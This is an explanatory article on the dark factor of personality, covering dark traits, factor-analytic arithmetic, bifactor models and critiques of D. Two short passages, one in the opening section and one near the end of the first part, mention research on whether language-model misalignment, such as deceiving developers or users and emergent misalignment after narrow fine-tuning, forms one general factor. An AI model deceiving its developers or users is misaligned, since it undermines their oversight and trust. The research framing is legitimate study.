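# The dark factor of personality, general-factor models of antisocial traits, and claims of a general misalignment factor in language models

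## Dark traits and what it means to find a general factor

The dark factor of personality (D) is a single disposition that some psychologists believe underlies dark traits such as manipulativeness, self-importance, callousness, cruelty and spite. Dark traits are personality traits, present to some degree across the general population, that go along with harming, exploiting or deceiving other people. Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed D in 2018. It is well established that people who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the rest, but researchers disagree about why. Moshagen and his colleagues attribute this to a common disposition. Some critics argue that what the traits share is an old trait under a new name, others that many separate causes could produce the same pattern, and others that some of the pattern is an artefact of the questionnaires and statistics.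 Since 2026, researchers have applied the same methods to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and they disagree on whether misbehaviour in those systems forms one factor or several.

Both debates concern a general factor, a single dimension on which all or nearly all of the scores in a set load in the same direction. Such a factor can appear under surprisingly weak conditions.

### The traits and the growing list

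Clinicians first described narcissism and psychopathy as disorders, but research on dark traits concerns milder forms that don't amount to a diagnosis. The participants are ordinary people, who usually rate how much they agree with statements about themselves.

Machiavellianism is the trait most directly concerned with manipulation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) divides it into a belief that manipulation works, a cynical view of human nature and a habit of putting expediency above principle. A typical statement from the 1970 questionnaire is "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there". Narcissism, in the everyday sense used here, combines an inflated view of oneself with a strong desire for admiration and a sense of entitlement ("I insist on getting the respect that is due me"). Psychopathy combines impulsiveness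 with a lack of concern for other people and for rules. People high in psychopathy typically see no reason to feel guilty after hurting someone. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain, and the statements that measure it range from "I enjoy hurting people" to milder ones about liking violent sports or jokes at someone's expense.

Spitefulness is unusual among the dark traits. *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, 2014) defines it as harming another person in a way that also harms oneself. A spiteful person would agree that seeing others punished can be "worth a little suffering on my part". The paper describes a 1996 experiment in which a stranger divides $20 and offers the participant $2. A participant who refuses gets $1, and the stranger gets nothing. When participants knew the size of the pot and believed the stranger knew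 about the $1, over a third refused, giving up $1 to deprive the stranger of $18. This seems like the opposite of Machiavellian calculation, and Marcus and colleagues saw reason to expect only a weak link between the two traits. Yet in their samples of 946 students and 297 adults recruited online, spitefulness correlated positively with Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. Such findings make a common core an attractive explanation for why these traits occur together.

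The grouping began with Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which Paulhus and Williams (2002) named jointly in *The Dark Triad of personality* while testing whether the three were really one trait. They gave standard questionnaires to 245 psychology students and found correlations of .25 to .50 between the traits. (A correlation runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) Narcissists, and to a lesser extent psychopaths, overestimated their own intelligence, while Machiavellians did not. Of the Big Five, the broad traits that personality psychologists commonly use, only low agreeableness was associated with all three. Paulhus and Williams concluded that the three were "overlapping but distinct constructs".

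Researchers soon proposed adding other traits to the triad. *Screening for Dark Personalities*, which introduced the Short Dark Tetrad questionnaire, lists spitefulness, moral disengagement and schadenfreude among the candidates. It argues for sadism as the fourth member because sadists share the triad's callousness but also enjoy cruelty for its own sake. The 2018 study that proposed D covered nine traits. A popular summary from the University of Copenhagen, *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, lists them as egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement (thinking that lets a person act unethically without distress), narcissism, psychological entitlement, psychopathy, sadism, self-interest and spitefulness.

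A year later, *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) expanded the list to twelve traits. It dropped self-interest, because wanting status or money for oneself rarely harms anyone else, and added greed, self-centredness and two forms of amoralism, one brutal and one born of frustration. It left out envy as a passing emotion. To find candidates, the researchers had searched ten psychology journals for recent articles on dark traits, read reviews and taken suggestions from colleagues in the field. This is a sensible way to compile a list, but it means that any general factor is extracted from traits that psychologists happened to find interesting and had already judged to belong together.

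### One factor from three correlations

Two groups of researchers conducted large reviews of how much the traits in the original triad overlap. O'Boyle and colleagues pooled research from 1951 to 2011 and found average correlations of .23 between Machiavellianism and narcissism, .46 between Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and .42 between narcissism and psychopathy. Each average drew on 32 to 44 studies with several thousand participants. In *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, Muris, Merckelbach and colleagues (2017) found correlations of .34, .58 and .38 for the same pairs, in the same order.

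O'Boyle and colleagues judged from their results that the traits were distinct enough to measure separately, but Muris and colleagues, interpreting their own results, doubted this. There is no cutoff above which a correlation shows that two traits are really one, so the judgment depends a good deal on what the person making it wants to use the traits for.

Factor analysis is an attempt to do better than eyeballing. Its basic model, the common-factor model, treats each score as the sum of a shared part and a private part:

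score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is a quantity that nobody observes directly, and each person has one value on it. The loading is how strongly an indicator (here, a trait score) reflects the factor, and the remainder is everything else in the score, including chance. The model requires the remainders to be independent of the factor and of one another, according to University of Toronto lecture slides on factor analysis, so whatever two traits have in common must come through the factor. If all scores are standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the correlation between any two traits equals the product of their loadings.

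That makes it possible to work backwards. Write M, N and P for the loadings of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The three correlations are M × N, M × P and N × P. Multiply the two that involve psychopathy, divide by the one that does not, and M and N cancel, leaving P squared. In the O'Boyle data:

P = √(.46 × .42 / .23) = √.84 ≈ .92

M = √(.23 × .46 / .42) = √.25 ≈ .50

N = √(.23 × .42 / .46) = √.21 ≈ .46

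Applying the same steps to the Muris correlations gives loadings of .72 for Machiavellianism, .81 for psychopathy and .47 for narcissism. Both sets of correlations yield a general factor on which every trait has a positive, nontrivial loading.

So far the calculation has tested nothing. The three loadings were calculated from three correlations and reproduce them exactly, as they would for many other sets of three positive correlations. Another set of University of Toronto slides explains that with three correlations and three unknown loadings, no equations are left over to check the model. The direction of the factor is also arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every loading leaves the correlations unchanged, so the factor could equally be described as darkness or decency.

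A three-indicator model can fail only by producing an impossible result, such as a loading above 1, which would require the remainder to have negative variance. The Dark Triad comes close to this. Random error in a questionnaire pulls its correlations towards zero, and researchers often correct for this by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. (For psychopathy and narcissism in Paulhus and Williams's students, the correction turns .50 into .61.) The corrected correlations in O'Boyle and colleagues' review are .30, .59 and .51. The formula then gives psychopathy a loading just above 1, which rounds to 1.00.

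A loading of 1 means that the "common" factor accounts for all the variation in psychopathy, so the factor is just psychopathy. The correlation between Machiavellianism and narcissism is then exactly what one would expect if each were related to psychopathy and they shared nothing else (.59 × .51 = .30). *Reimagining Malevolence*, a primer on dark personality, notes that analyses of the Dark Triad have tended to find psychopathy at its centre, which is consistent with these figures. But the result is fragile. With the uncorrected correlations, the model breaks down if the correlation between Machiavellianism and narcissism falls below .19. O'Boyle and colleagues estimate that the true value lies between .16 and .30 in 80% of populations, a range that includes .19.

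The Muris factor accounts for 52% of the variance in Machiavellianism and 65% of the variance in psychopathy (the squares of the loadings), whereas the O'Boyle factor accounts for 25% and 84%. A researcher who named each factor after the traits that dominate it would call the O'Boyle factor "psychopathy" and the Muris factor something like "callous manipulation". The factors presumably differ because the mix of studies changed between O'Boyle's analysis in 2012 and Muris's in 2017, not because people did. The questionnaires probably changed too, since the short scales that made the Dark Triad easy to study appeared in 2010 and 2014, too late for most of the research that O'Boyle and colleagues collected. Each of the 2012 correlations also comes from a different collection of studies, because few of the original researchers had measured more than one of the traits in the same people. The O'Boyle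 factor therefore doesn't describe any group of people that anyone tested.

More traits allow a more thorough test of a one-factor model. Four traits give six correlations from which to estimate four loadings, which leaves two equations to check. If one factor accounts for everything the four share, the correlation of Machiavellianism with narcissism times that of psychopathy with sadism must equal the corresponding product for each of the other two ways of pairing the traits. Twelve traits give 66 correlations and 12 loadings, which leaves 54 equations to check. A long list of dark traits is therefore useful for testing the model, even if one objects to how psychologists compiled it.

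### Components, factors and bifactor models

Researchers report "a general factor" after running several different procedures, and these do not all estimate the same thing.

The simplest is principal component analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of their total variance as possible. It makes no claim about causes and has no place for a remainder, so it mixes what the traits share with what is peculiar to each. The difference shows up when both methods run on the same correlations:

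| Trait | O'Boyle and colleagues: common factor | O'Boyle and colleagues: first component | Muris and colleagues: common factor | Muris and colleagues: first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | .50 | .74 | .72 | .83 |
| Narcissism | .46 | .70 | .47 | .69 |
| Psychopathy | .92 | .85 | .81 | .85 |

The component looks stronger than the common factor, and its loadings are more even. From the same O'Boyle data, the component captures 58% of the variance of the three traits and the common factor captures 43%. Narcissism's loading is marginal on the factor but solid on the component. Component loadings are higher partly because each trait's own score is included in the sum, so the trait is being correlated in part with itself.

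A first component of this sort is also guaranteed when every correlation in a set is positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. A theorem of matrix algebra ensures that the component then gives every indicator a weight of the same sign. If a paper reports that all the correlations are positive, it adds no new finding by reporting that all the indicators load positively on the first component.

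Researchers usually decide how many components to keep by using parallel analysis. Each component has an eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures, counted in units of one indicator. For the O'Boyle correlations the eigenvalues are 1.75, .77 and .48, which add up to 3 because there are three traits. If the traits were uncorrelated, all three eigenvalues would be 1 in an infinitely large sample, but in a real sample chance pushes the first somewhat higher. To account for this, the researcher generates many sets of random numbers with as many people and indicators as the real data, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps only the real components whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding random ones. With thousands of participants the random eigenvalues stay near 1, so only the first component is kept.

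The number of factors an analysis finds depends on which statements go into it. When 999 students rated 33 statements for *Screening for Dark Personalities*, parallel analysis supported four factors, one for each member of the tetrad, with correlations between .14 and .44. Its developers wanted four separable scales, and they later dropped the statements about physical cruelty because these also loaded on psychopathy. Moshagen and colleagues instead searched the scales of twelve dark traits for the statements that best indicated D, and ended with sets of 70, 35 and 16 that fit a single factor well. Each team got roughly the structure it was aiming for. Selecting statements cannot create an overlap between traits, but it can make an existing one more or less prominent.

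Four correlated factors may still share a general factor one level above them. In a higher-order model, the general factor affects the statements only through the traits, so the ratio of general to specific contributions must be the same for every statement within a trait. Suppose psychopathy loads .8 on the general factor, which leaves a part specific to psychopathy with a loading of .6, and two statements load .7 and .5 on psychopathy. The general factor then contributes .56 to the first statement and .40 to the second, and the specific part contributes .42 and .30, a ratio of four to three in both cases.

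A bifactor model lifts the restriction. Each statement reflects the general factor directly and also reflects one specific factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated:

score = general loading × general factor + specific loading × specific factor + remainder

In this kind of model, one psychopathy statement may measure almost only the general factor, while another measures almost only the factor specific to psychopathy. The 2018 study of D used such a model on 93 statements from nine scales, and about a quarter of them loaded only weakly on the general factor. This flexibility is useful when the statements really do differ in this way, but it also makes it easier for the model to fit well, whatever produced the scores.

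A factor called "psychopathy" covers psychopathy as a whole in a higher-order model, but in a bifactor model it covers only what remains once the general factor is removed, perhaps impulsiveness and little else. Such remainders can correlate with other measures in unexpected ways. O'Boyle and colleagues found a similar effect with a different method. Psychopathy on its own had a very small positive correlation, .06, with counterproductive behaviour at work, such as theft and bullying. With Machiavellianism and narcissism held constant, the relation became negative, at -.19, or -.39 after correction for unreliability. Taken literally, this would mean that among people equally high in Machiavellianism and narcissism, the more psychopathic ones behave better at work. O'Boyle and colleagues thought the result was most likely a statistical artefact, and they are surely right to distrust it.

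### Three readings of a general factor

The idea of a general factor D is modeled on the English psychologist Charles Spearman's work on intelligence. Early in the twentieth century, he noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Psychologists have argued ever since about what g is, and the possible answers apply almost unchanged to D.

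On the common-cause reading, the factor represents something real in the person that produces the scores. Moshagen and colleagues take this view of D. They describe it as a disposition to put one's own benefit ahead of other people's, backed by beliefs that justify doing so, and they call each dark trait a "flavored manifestation" of it. They also borrow Spearman's principle of the "indifference of the indicator", which holds that if the cause is real, it should not matter much which scores a researcher uses to detect it, provided there are enough of them and they are varied enough. They report that random subsets of their statements yield nearly the same D as the full set. This gives the principle some support, but subsets of one pool were always likely to resemble each other. The two versions of the triad factor show how badly a narrow set of indicators can work, but they do not refute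 the principle, because three traits are too few to meet its condition.

If a common disposition causes the dark traits, changing it should change all of them. And if that disposition were the only thing connecting the traits to bad conduct, the traits that reflect it best should also predict bad conduct best. But in the O'Boyle data, psychopathy had the weakest correlation with misbehaviour at work despite its loading of .92, while narcissism, with a loading of .46, had the strongest, at .35. This result calls for caution because the psychopathy samples included many police officers, soldiers and prison guards, and psychopathy was less related to workplace misconduct among people in authority. Still, this kind of evidence could count against a common cause, and further correlations among the traits themselves would not provide it.

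On the more modest summary reading, a general factor may only describe the fact that dark traits go together, just as a consumer price index summarizes price rises without causing them. The traits might go together because they reinforce one another, or because each has many causes and some of the causes overlap. A psychologist who holds this view can still use D scores to predict who will cheat, but cannot say that D causes the cheating.

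On the measurement reading, part of the factor comes from the questionnaire. The people in these studies mostly describe themselves, and someone who readily admits to unflattering things, or who tends to agree with any statement, will score high on every scale. Psychologists use the term method variance for differences in scores that come from how a trait is measured rather than from the trait itself. The common-factor equation can't be used to tell method variance from a disposition. If three traits are unrelated but a habit of agreeing supplies a tenth of the variance in each score, all three correlations between the scores will be .10, and the equation will give a general factor with loadings of .32.

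Some of the overlap among dark traits could come from how people answer questionnaires. Every measure of the Dark Triad that O'Boyle and colleagues found was a self-report, and they remark that researchers on these traits had "all but ignored" method variance. Of the 93 statements in the 2018 study of D, only 10 were worded so that agreement meant less darkness, so a habit of agreeing could inflate scores on the rest. *Screening for Dark Personalities* estimated that habit in 660 students and removed its effect. The correlations among its four scales fell only slightly, from a range of .20 to .51 to a range of .16 to .49, so the habit explains little of the overlap there. That correction would not catch differences in people's willingness to admit to nasty things.

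The three readings can all be partly true of the same factor. Part of the overlap could come from a real disposition, part from smaller, interconnected causes, and the rest from the questionnaires.

The same problem arises when language models are scored on tests of conduct. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Misalignment is a tendency to act against what developers or users intend, for instance by deceiving them. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. If models that do badly on one test also do badly on others, or if training a model to misbehave in one way makes it misbehave in other ways too, a single dimension may underlie the results, a general misalignment factor. Researchers are now asking whether such a dimension exists and, if so, whether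 it is a cause of the misbehaviour, a summary of the scores or a product of the tests.

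## The view that one disposition produces all dark traits

Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018), in *The dark core of personality*, define D as "the general tendency to maximize one's individual utility" while disregarding, accepting or malevolently provoking harm to others, together with beliefs that serve as justifications. They interpret this general factor as the common cause of dark traits. Since 2018 they have built questionnaires to measure D and tested what it predicts.

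### What the definition covers

"Utility" is an economist's word for the benefit a person gets from something. Here it includes money, status, pleasure and a feeling of superiority. Disutility, the harm to others, can be material, emotional or physical.

The words "disregarding, accepting or malevolently provoking" describe different attitudes to harming others. Moshagen and colleagues (2019) suggested that someone high in psychopathy may hardly notice that others are getting hurt, a Machiavellian notices and doesn't care, and a sadist finds the harm itself rewarding. Justifying beliefs are more important in narcissism, according to Hilbig, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) in *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences*. People who are sure they deserve more than others can use that belief to justify taking more.

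Spitefulness fits the definition less easily. The participants who gave up $1 so that a stranger would lose $18 count as maximizing utility only because the satisfaction of seeing the stranger lose counts as utility, and it was evidently worth more to them than the dollar. But if any satisfaction counts, a person who gives to charity for the warm feeling is maximizing utility too. The first clause of the definition then excludes almost nothing, so the clauses about harm and justification have to distinguish the dark disposition from others.

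The theory requires only that a person has some belief that makes the harm seem acceptable, such as that they are entitled to special treatment, that only the ruthless get by, or that other people are stupid and deserve what they get. This makes D broader than an earlier proposal by Jones and Figueredo (2013), who took the core of the Dark Triad to be callousness and manipulation. D also covers exploitation without manipulation, and harm that also disadvantages the perpetrator.

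Much behaviour falls outside the definition. Working hard for a promotion is self-interested but need not hurt anyone. A boxer hurts his opponent, but the opponent has agreed to the fight, so this is not obviously a harm imposed on him for someone else's gain. A shopkeeper who deals honestly so that customers come back is maximizing her own utility without harming anyone, though she might still be high in D and cheat tourists, who are unlikely to return.

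Parts of the dark traits also fall outside D. Psychopathy usually includes disinhibition, meaning poor planning, weak self-control and a preference for immediate rewards, none of which is malevolent in itself. Narcissism can include outgoing assertiveness or vulnerability. Moshagen and his colleagues think such features help distinguish the traits from one another, and attribute everything malevolent in each trait to D. This is a strong claim, and it can be tested. If it is right, a researcher who already knows a person's level of D should learn little more from measuring any dark trait about how far that person puts their own gain above other people's.

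### Why the choice of indicators is supposed not to matter

Moshagen and colleagues call D a "fluid" construct. No particular set of statements defines it, and any questionnaire for a dark trait measures D to some extent. But a psychopathy scale mainly measures psychopathy, along with things like disinhibition that have little to do with D. Measuring D itself therefore requires many statements from many traits, so that the peculiarities of each cancel out. Spearman's principle of the indifference of the indicator rests on the same reasoning.

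In the group's test of the principle, the random subsets of statements that yielded nearly the same D also predicted people's later dark traits about equally well. Most of this agreement follows from arithmetic. The standard measure of how well a questionnaire's statements hang together is .97 for the 70-statement version of D that the group published in 2019. That implies an average correlation between any two statements of about .32. Split the 70 at random into halves of 35, and the two half-scores should correlate at about

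(35 × .32) / (1 + 34 × .32) ≈ .94

even though they have no statement in common. The formula uses only the average correlation and says nothing about where it came from. If the average were just .10, two halves of 35 would still correlate at .80. A habit of agreeing with statements, or a tangle of small overlapping causes, would pass this test as easily as a disposition.

Indicators from outside the pool would be a harder test. If D is real and does not depend on which indicators are used to measure it, it should also show up in what people do when real money is at stake and in how people who know them describe them. The group has tested behavior with real money several times. Its paper *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality in German* (Bader, Horsten and colleagues, 2022) tested German versions of the questionnaires on more than 33,000 people and also compared self-ratings with ratings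 by others.

### From 93 statements to 70

The original evidence, the bifactor model of 93 statements, came from four studies with more than 2,500 participants in total. According to the group's later summary, D correlated with aggression, dominance, and a lack of empathy and warmth, and it predicted selfish and dishonest behaviour. The specific factors rarely improved these predictions, least of all for behaviour. Some of the 93 statements were weak indicators, which is unsurprising because they were written to measure something else.

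In their 2019 study, Moshagen and colleagues looked for better statements for measuring D. They started with 184 statements covering twelve traits and reworded about a third of them, so that agreeing with about half of the full set would indicate less darkness. Press coverage of D had brought tens of thousands of people to the group's website, where they could get their own score by answering a random selection of the statements. These visitors were not a random sample of the population. The researchers used three samples of them, of 7,226, 74,477 and 77,218 people, to choose the statements, and four further samples to check the result, for a total of more than 165,000 people.

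After an early round of pruning, 162 statements remained. Parallel analysis supported 14 factors, roughly what one would expect from a general factor plus one for each trait. The first factor was by far the largest, with an eigenvalue of 43.3, and explained 27% of the variance in the answers. The other 13 explained between 1% and 3% each.

The researchers cut the pool again, to 118 statements, by dropping weak and repetitive ones, and fitted a bifactor model. D accounted for 78% of the common variance, which is only the variance in answers that the general and specific factors explain together. The average loading on D was .52, so D explained roughly a quarter of the variance in answers to a typical statement (.52 squared is .27), and a person's answer to any one statement is a weak indicator of their D.

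Psychopathy was an extreme case, with D accounting for 92% of the common variance in its statements. The variance of the factor specific to psychopathy was indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 77,218. Psychopathy was also nearly identical to the common factor in the much smaller calculation from the Dark Triad correlations. This could mean that psychopathy is almost pure D, or that D is psychopathy without the impulsiveness. The near-identity is partly a result of how Moshagen and colleagues chose the statements. They removed four about disinhibition because these were only loosely related to the total score, though they also wrote five new ones about impulse control.

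The researchers made the final selection with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution that generates many sets of statements, then repeatedly keeps the best, recombines them and makes random changes. The best sets loaded strongly on a single factor, gave scores close to those from all 118 statements, drew on a variety of traits, and worked similarly for men and women and across ages and countries. This produced the 70-statement questionnaire, from which the researchers derived shorter versions of 35 and 16 statements. Scores on the 70 correlated .97 with scores on the pool of 162. When 77 people retook the test after about five weeks, their two scores correlated .95.

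In the new samples, D accounted for 85% of the common variance of the 70 statements. Six of the twelve specific factors had no variance left, and the researchers had to drop them to get the model to run. They acknowledge that this was likely partly because they had picked statements for their relation to D. The 70-statement version measures D well if D exists, but its clean structure is not further evidence that D exists.

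### What people do with real money

In 2019 the group included three behavioural tasks, one for each attitude to harm in the definition, to test whether its dark-factor questionnaire predicted behaviour as well as answers to other questionnaires.

| Attitude to harm | What the participant could do | Correlation of D with the darker choice |
|---|---|---|
| Disregarding it | Claim to have tossed two heads, to get out of tedious work | .34 |
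| Accepting it | Keep more money at a stranger's expense | .43 |
| Provoking it | Give up money so that a stranger gets even less | .22 |

In the coin task, participants tossed a coin twice in private and could skip three dull searches through lists of made-up words if they reported two heads. The chance of two heads is one in four, so if 40% of participants report them, researchers can infer that a fifth of those who didn't get two heads lied. Because the researchers can't tell which participants lied, they apply a statistical correction to the correlation.

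These correlations are respectable for a personality questionnaire and a single decision. They account for 12%, 18% and 5% of the variance. The lowest figure is for the task closest to spite and sadism, where D should improve most on plain selfishness as a predictor. The coin task is also a loose match for the part of the definition it is meant to test. Everyone received full payment whether or not they did the searches, so it is hard to say whom a lie harmed, other than the researchers.

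A summary score could also have produced all three correlations. The view's distinctive claim is that the individual traits add nothing beyond the shared disposition. The group tested this claim on a much larger scale three years later.

### Fifty-eight traits against one

Hilbig and colleagues used a long-running German project in which the same adults filled in questionnaires on many occasions. They measured D on the first occasion, and about 110 days later 2,707 participants made six decisions about dividing money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. In one decision, the participant always got 85 points and chose how many the stranger got, from 15 to 85. Only someone who wanted to have more than the stranger had a reason to pick 15. In other decisions, being generous cost the participant points. Every 10 points were worth €0.20, and one randomly drawn decision determined the payment.

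The six answers combine into an angle:

angle = arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)]

Someone who cares only about their own payoff scores near 0°, and someone who always tries to beat the stranger by as much as possible scores about −16°. Most people scored much higher, with a median of 35°, which indicates that they gave real weight to the stranger's payoff.

The competing predictors were 58 traits and beliefs, including sadism, greed, compassion, empathy, Big Five agreeableness, and social dominance (wanting some groups to rank above others). To choose them, four people rated whether each of 73 candidates had anything to do with weighing one's own gain against another's. Two were authors who had no access to the data, and two were outside experts. The researchers then measured how much more of the variation in the angle each predictor explained when added to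 D. They counted a gain as meaningful if it reached 1.8% of the variance, a conventional threshold for a small effect.

Of the 58 traits, 57 did not add a meaningful amount to D, and the median gain was 0.1%. Limiting the comparison to the 37 traits that the raters considered most clearly relevant made hardly any difference. D added a meaningful amount to 46 of the 58 traits. The exceptions included honesty-humility, the main alternative candidate for the common core. *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility* found that it shares about 66% of its variance with D.

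The published medians make it possible to see why the gains were so small. The typical trait correlated .51 with D, and D correlated .27 with selfishness in the decisions. If a trait matters only because it reflects D, its own correlation with selfishness should be the product, .51 × .27, or about .14. The actual median was .17. The gain from adding a second predictor is

(actual correlation − product)² / (1 − correlation with D²)

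which gives .03² / .74, or about 0.1%. This is close to what the theory requires.

The 1.8% bar was demanding. By the same formula, a typical trait would have needed a correlation of about .25 with selfishness to clear it, almost as high as D's. D plus any one trait explained only about 8% of the variation, so the trait had to contribute more than a fifth of what the two explained together. The result of 57 out of 58 is therefore less decisive than it sounds, though the average gain of 0.3% was still far below the bar.

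The individual traits added almost no information beyond D about how people split money with a stranger. This is the best evidence in the programme that D is more than a convenient total, because part of an ordinary summary can predict an outcome better than the whole. Petrol prices, for example, predict how much people will drive better than the consumer price index does, even though petrol is in the index. The result implies that whatever the traits share is what matters for this kind of decision, but they could share more than one thing. If every dark trait were a similar blend of low empathy and distrust, the result would look the same.

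Hilbig and colleagues write that it would be "premature and a gross oversimplification" to claim that D makes the specific traits obsolete for every kind of bad behaviour. Dividing money in a calm, anonymous setting is unlike a fight or an act of revenge, and they had excluded traits such as vengefulness because the task gave participants nothing to avenge. They expect psychopathy to help predict, beyond D alone, behaviour that is both harmful and impulsive, such as reckless driving.

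### Beliefs that excuse the harm

Only the competitive jungle world view, the belief that life is a ruthless struggle in which winning is everything, met the threshold. It added 2.8% to D, or 2% when the researchers measured D with all 70 statements instead of 16. Participants reported this belief on the same occasion as they divided the money, over three months after the D questionnaire, and this timing may have given the belief an advantage over D.

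The result is awkward because D is supposed to include justifying beliefs. In the 2019 study, the same world view had correlated about .92 with D, which makes the two nearly interchangeable. One of the statements used to measure it, "It's a dog-eat-dog world where you have to be ruthless at times", would fit on a Machiavellianism scale. Because D includes this kind of belief by definition, the high correlation provides little independent support. D correlated less strongly with other beliefs, at about .60 with wanting some social groups to dominate others and between .21 and .28 with seeing the world as dangerous.

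*Making rights from wrongs* (Hilbig, Moshagen and colleagues, 2022) examines justifications more directly. It combines two approaches to explaining bad behaviour. Psychologists who study dark traits usually attribute it to stable differences between people, while social psychologists and behavioural economists have tended to emphasise situations that let almost anyone do harm and still feel like a decent person. According to the paper, beliefs that excuse bad behaviour help people high in D act on their disposition, and these people choose excuses to suit the situation. The experiments used a coin-toss game, in which participants could lie, and a public goods game, in which they could profit from other people's contributions. The researchers measured 11 specific beliefs and asked participants who had lied or taken advantage why they did so.

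Hilbig and colleagues note in their study of the 58 traits that such beliefs, including distrust of others, correlate substantially more strongly with D than with low honesty-humility. This gives the theory some distinct content, since selfishness alone would not imply any particular view of the world. But people may think of these justifications only after they act. To show that the beliefs help produce the behaviour, an experimenter would have to remove the justification, for instance by convincing participants that the others are playing fair, and see whether people high in D then behave better.

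### Change over time and between countries

If D gives rise to the dark traits, it should shape how they develop. Zettler, Moshagen and Hilbig tested this by measuring people twice, four years apart. According to a summary of the study by Moshagen and colleagues, people largely kept their rank order on D, and their initial D scores predicted each dark trait four years later, often about as well as that trait's own initial score did. The summary also reports that changes in the traits correlated with changes in D.

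A made-up example shows how much of this a plain average would produce. Nine traits correlate .50 with one another at any one time. Over four years, each correlates .70 with itself and .40 with each of the others. The example assumes only these correlations, with no common cause. The sum of the nine scores correlates .78 with itself after four years, so it is more stable than any single trait. It also correlates .58 with each later trait, not far below the trait's correlation of .70 with itself. These correlations are high because the total averages out noise and includes the trait it is predicting. If several traits rise together over time, their total must also rise.

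The longitudinal results therefore fit the view that D is a disposition, but they would be roughly the same if it weren't. They do rule out passing moods on the day of the test as the source of the overlap between dark traits. Only an intervention on D itself could distinguish the two readings, and this study didn't include one.

The group has recently looked for possible causes in the societies people live in. In *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in "dark" personality across countries*, Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025) compared the D scores of about 1.8 million people in 183 countries, and of some 144,000 in the 50 US states, with data on corruption, inequality, poverty and violence from about twenty years earlier. People scored higher where conditions had been worse. Indonesia and Mexico scored higher than Denmark and New Zealand, and Nevada scored highest among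 the US states, followed by New York, Texas and South Dakota, as IBTimes UK reported in *Do You Live Here?*. That article presented the findings as proof that environments "fundamentally shape human character", but the University of Copenhagen's *"Dark" personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* describes the relation as clear but moderate.

The twenty-year gap is meant to ensure that the cause comes before the effect. Its value is limited because corrupt and unequal places tend to stay that way, so conditions two decades ago also predict conditions today. The theory includes a mechanism: someone who grows up watching cheats prosper has good reason to believe that the world is a competitive jungle. But the average D score would also rise if hard conditions increased greed, distrust and callousness through separate mechanisms. If corruption acts through a single disposition,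 it should have the largest effect on the traits that load most strongly on D. A study that reported each trait separately could test this.

### Whether the argument is circular

An obvious objection is that psychologists select these traits for being aversive, then present their shared aversiveness as a discovery. Some of the wording in this literature encourages that objection. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core of aversive personality* (2023) states that dark traits share an element of aversiveness "by definition" and are "consequently" related in the data.

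The best reply to the complaint is that the "consequently" doesn't follow, because traits can share a defining feature without occurring in the same people. All diseases are bad for one's health by definition, but a doctor who knows that a patient has gout learns little about whether the patient also has asthma. Greedy people could have turned out to be rarely cruel, or schemers too calculating to be spiteful. The definitions of the dark traits didn't guarantee that they would occur together in the same people, so the fact that they do is an empirical finding.

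The complaint is stronger when applied to how the researchers chose their statements. At several stages they removed statements that were only weakly related to the rest. When they later cut the set from 162 statements to 118, the variance captured by the first factor rose from 27% to 30%, and the average loading rose from .50 to .53. This selection evidently made an existing dimension somewhat clearer. The effect of earlier decisions, such as which traits to count as dark, is harder to judge.

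The theory could also become hard to falsify. It attributes everything malevolent in a trait to D, so if any trait predicted harm beyond D, a defender could call the extra part non-malevolent. In a 2017 study by Jones and Paulhus, all three Dark Triad traits predicted cheating when the risk of getting caught was low, but only psychopathy still predicted it when punishment was likely. Moshagen and colleagues attribute this to disinhibition, which they place outside D. They may well be right, but the behaviour is still cheating, and the explanation came after the result.

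D scores can also correlate with behaviour that the definition leaves out, such as risking harm to oneself. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* (Tiwari, Moshagen and colleagues, 2021) describes three studies with 689 people. People higher in D reported taking more financial, health-related and recreational risks, though the relation was not always statistically significant. The researchers had some theoretical reasons to expect the link, but it could also mean that some of the recklessness they had tried to keep out of D is still in the scores.

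Researchers can avoid this kind of self-protection by deciding in advance what D has to explain and letting people with no stake in the outcome make some of those decisions. The study of 58 traits came close to this. Outside experts helped judge which traits were relevant, and Hilbig and colleagues set a numerical threshold for failure. When the competitive jungle world view met that threshold, they accepted that this belief may contain something malevolent that D does not. However, they had not preregistered the study, so readers have to trust that they set the threshold before seeing the results.

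## The view that the common core is low honesty-humility or antagonism

Before anyone proposed D, psychologists had suggested several candidates for what the dark traits have in common. One was callousness, a lack of concern for other people's feelings, which Jones and Figueredo combined with manipulation. Another was a fast life-history strategy, a term from evolutionary biology for putting effort into mating and quick rewards rather than health and children. Horsten (2023), in *Manoeuvering through the jangle jungle*, considers all of these too narrow. A fast strategy, for example, doesn't fit someone who patiently cheats on their taxes. Horsten, Thielmann and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the equivalence of the aversive core of personality*, found a correlation of only -.22 between D and a slow life-history strategy, or about 5% shared variance.

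The two strongest alternatives to D come from standard models of normal personality. Some researchers think the core is low honesty-humility, and others think it is antagonism, the low end of agreeableness. If either group is right, D is an existing trait with a new name, and treating it as a separate trait is an example of what psychologists call the jangle fallacy, the mistake of treating one thing as two because it has two names. Grit is a well-known possible example, since much of it may just be conscientiousness. The word "agreeableness" can lead to the opposite mistake, the jingle fallacy, which is treating two things as one because they share a name.

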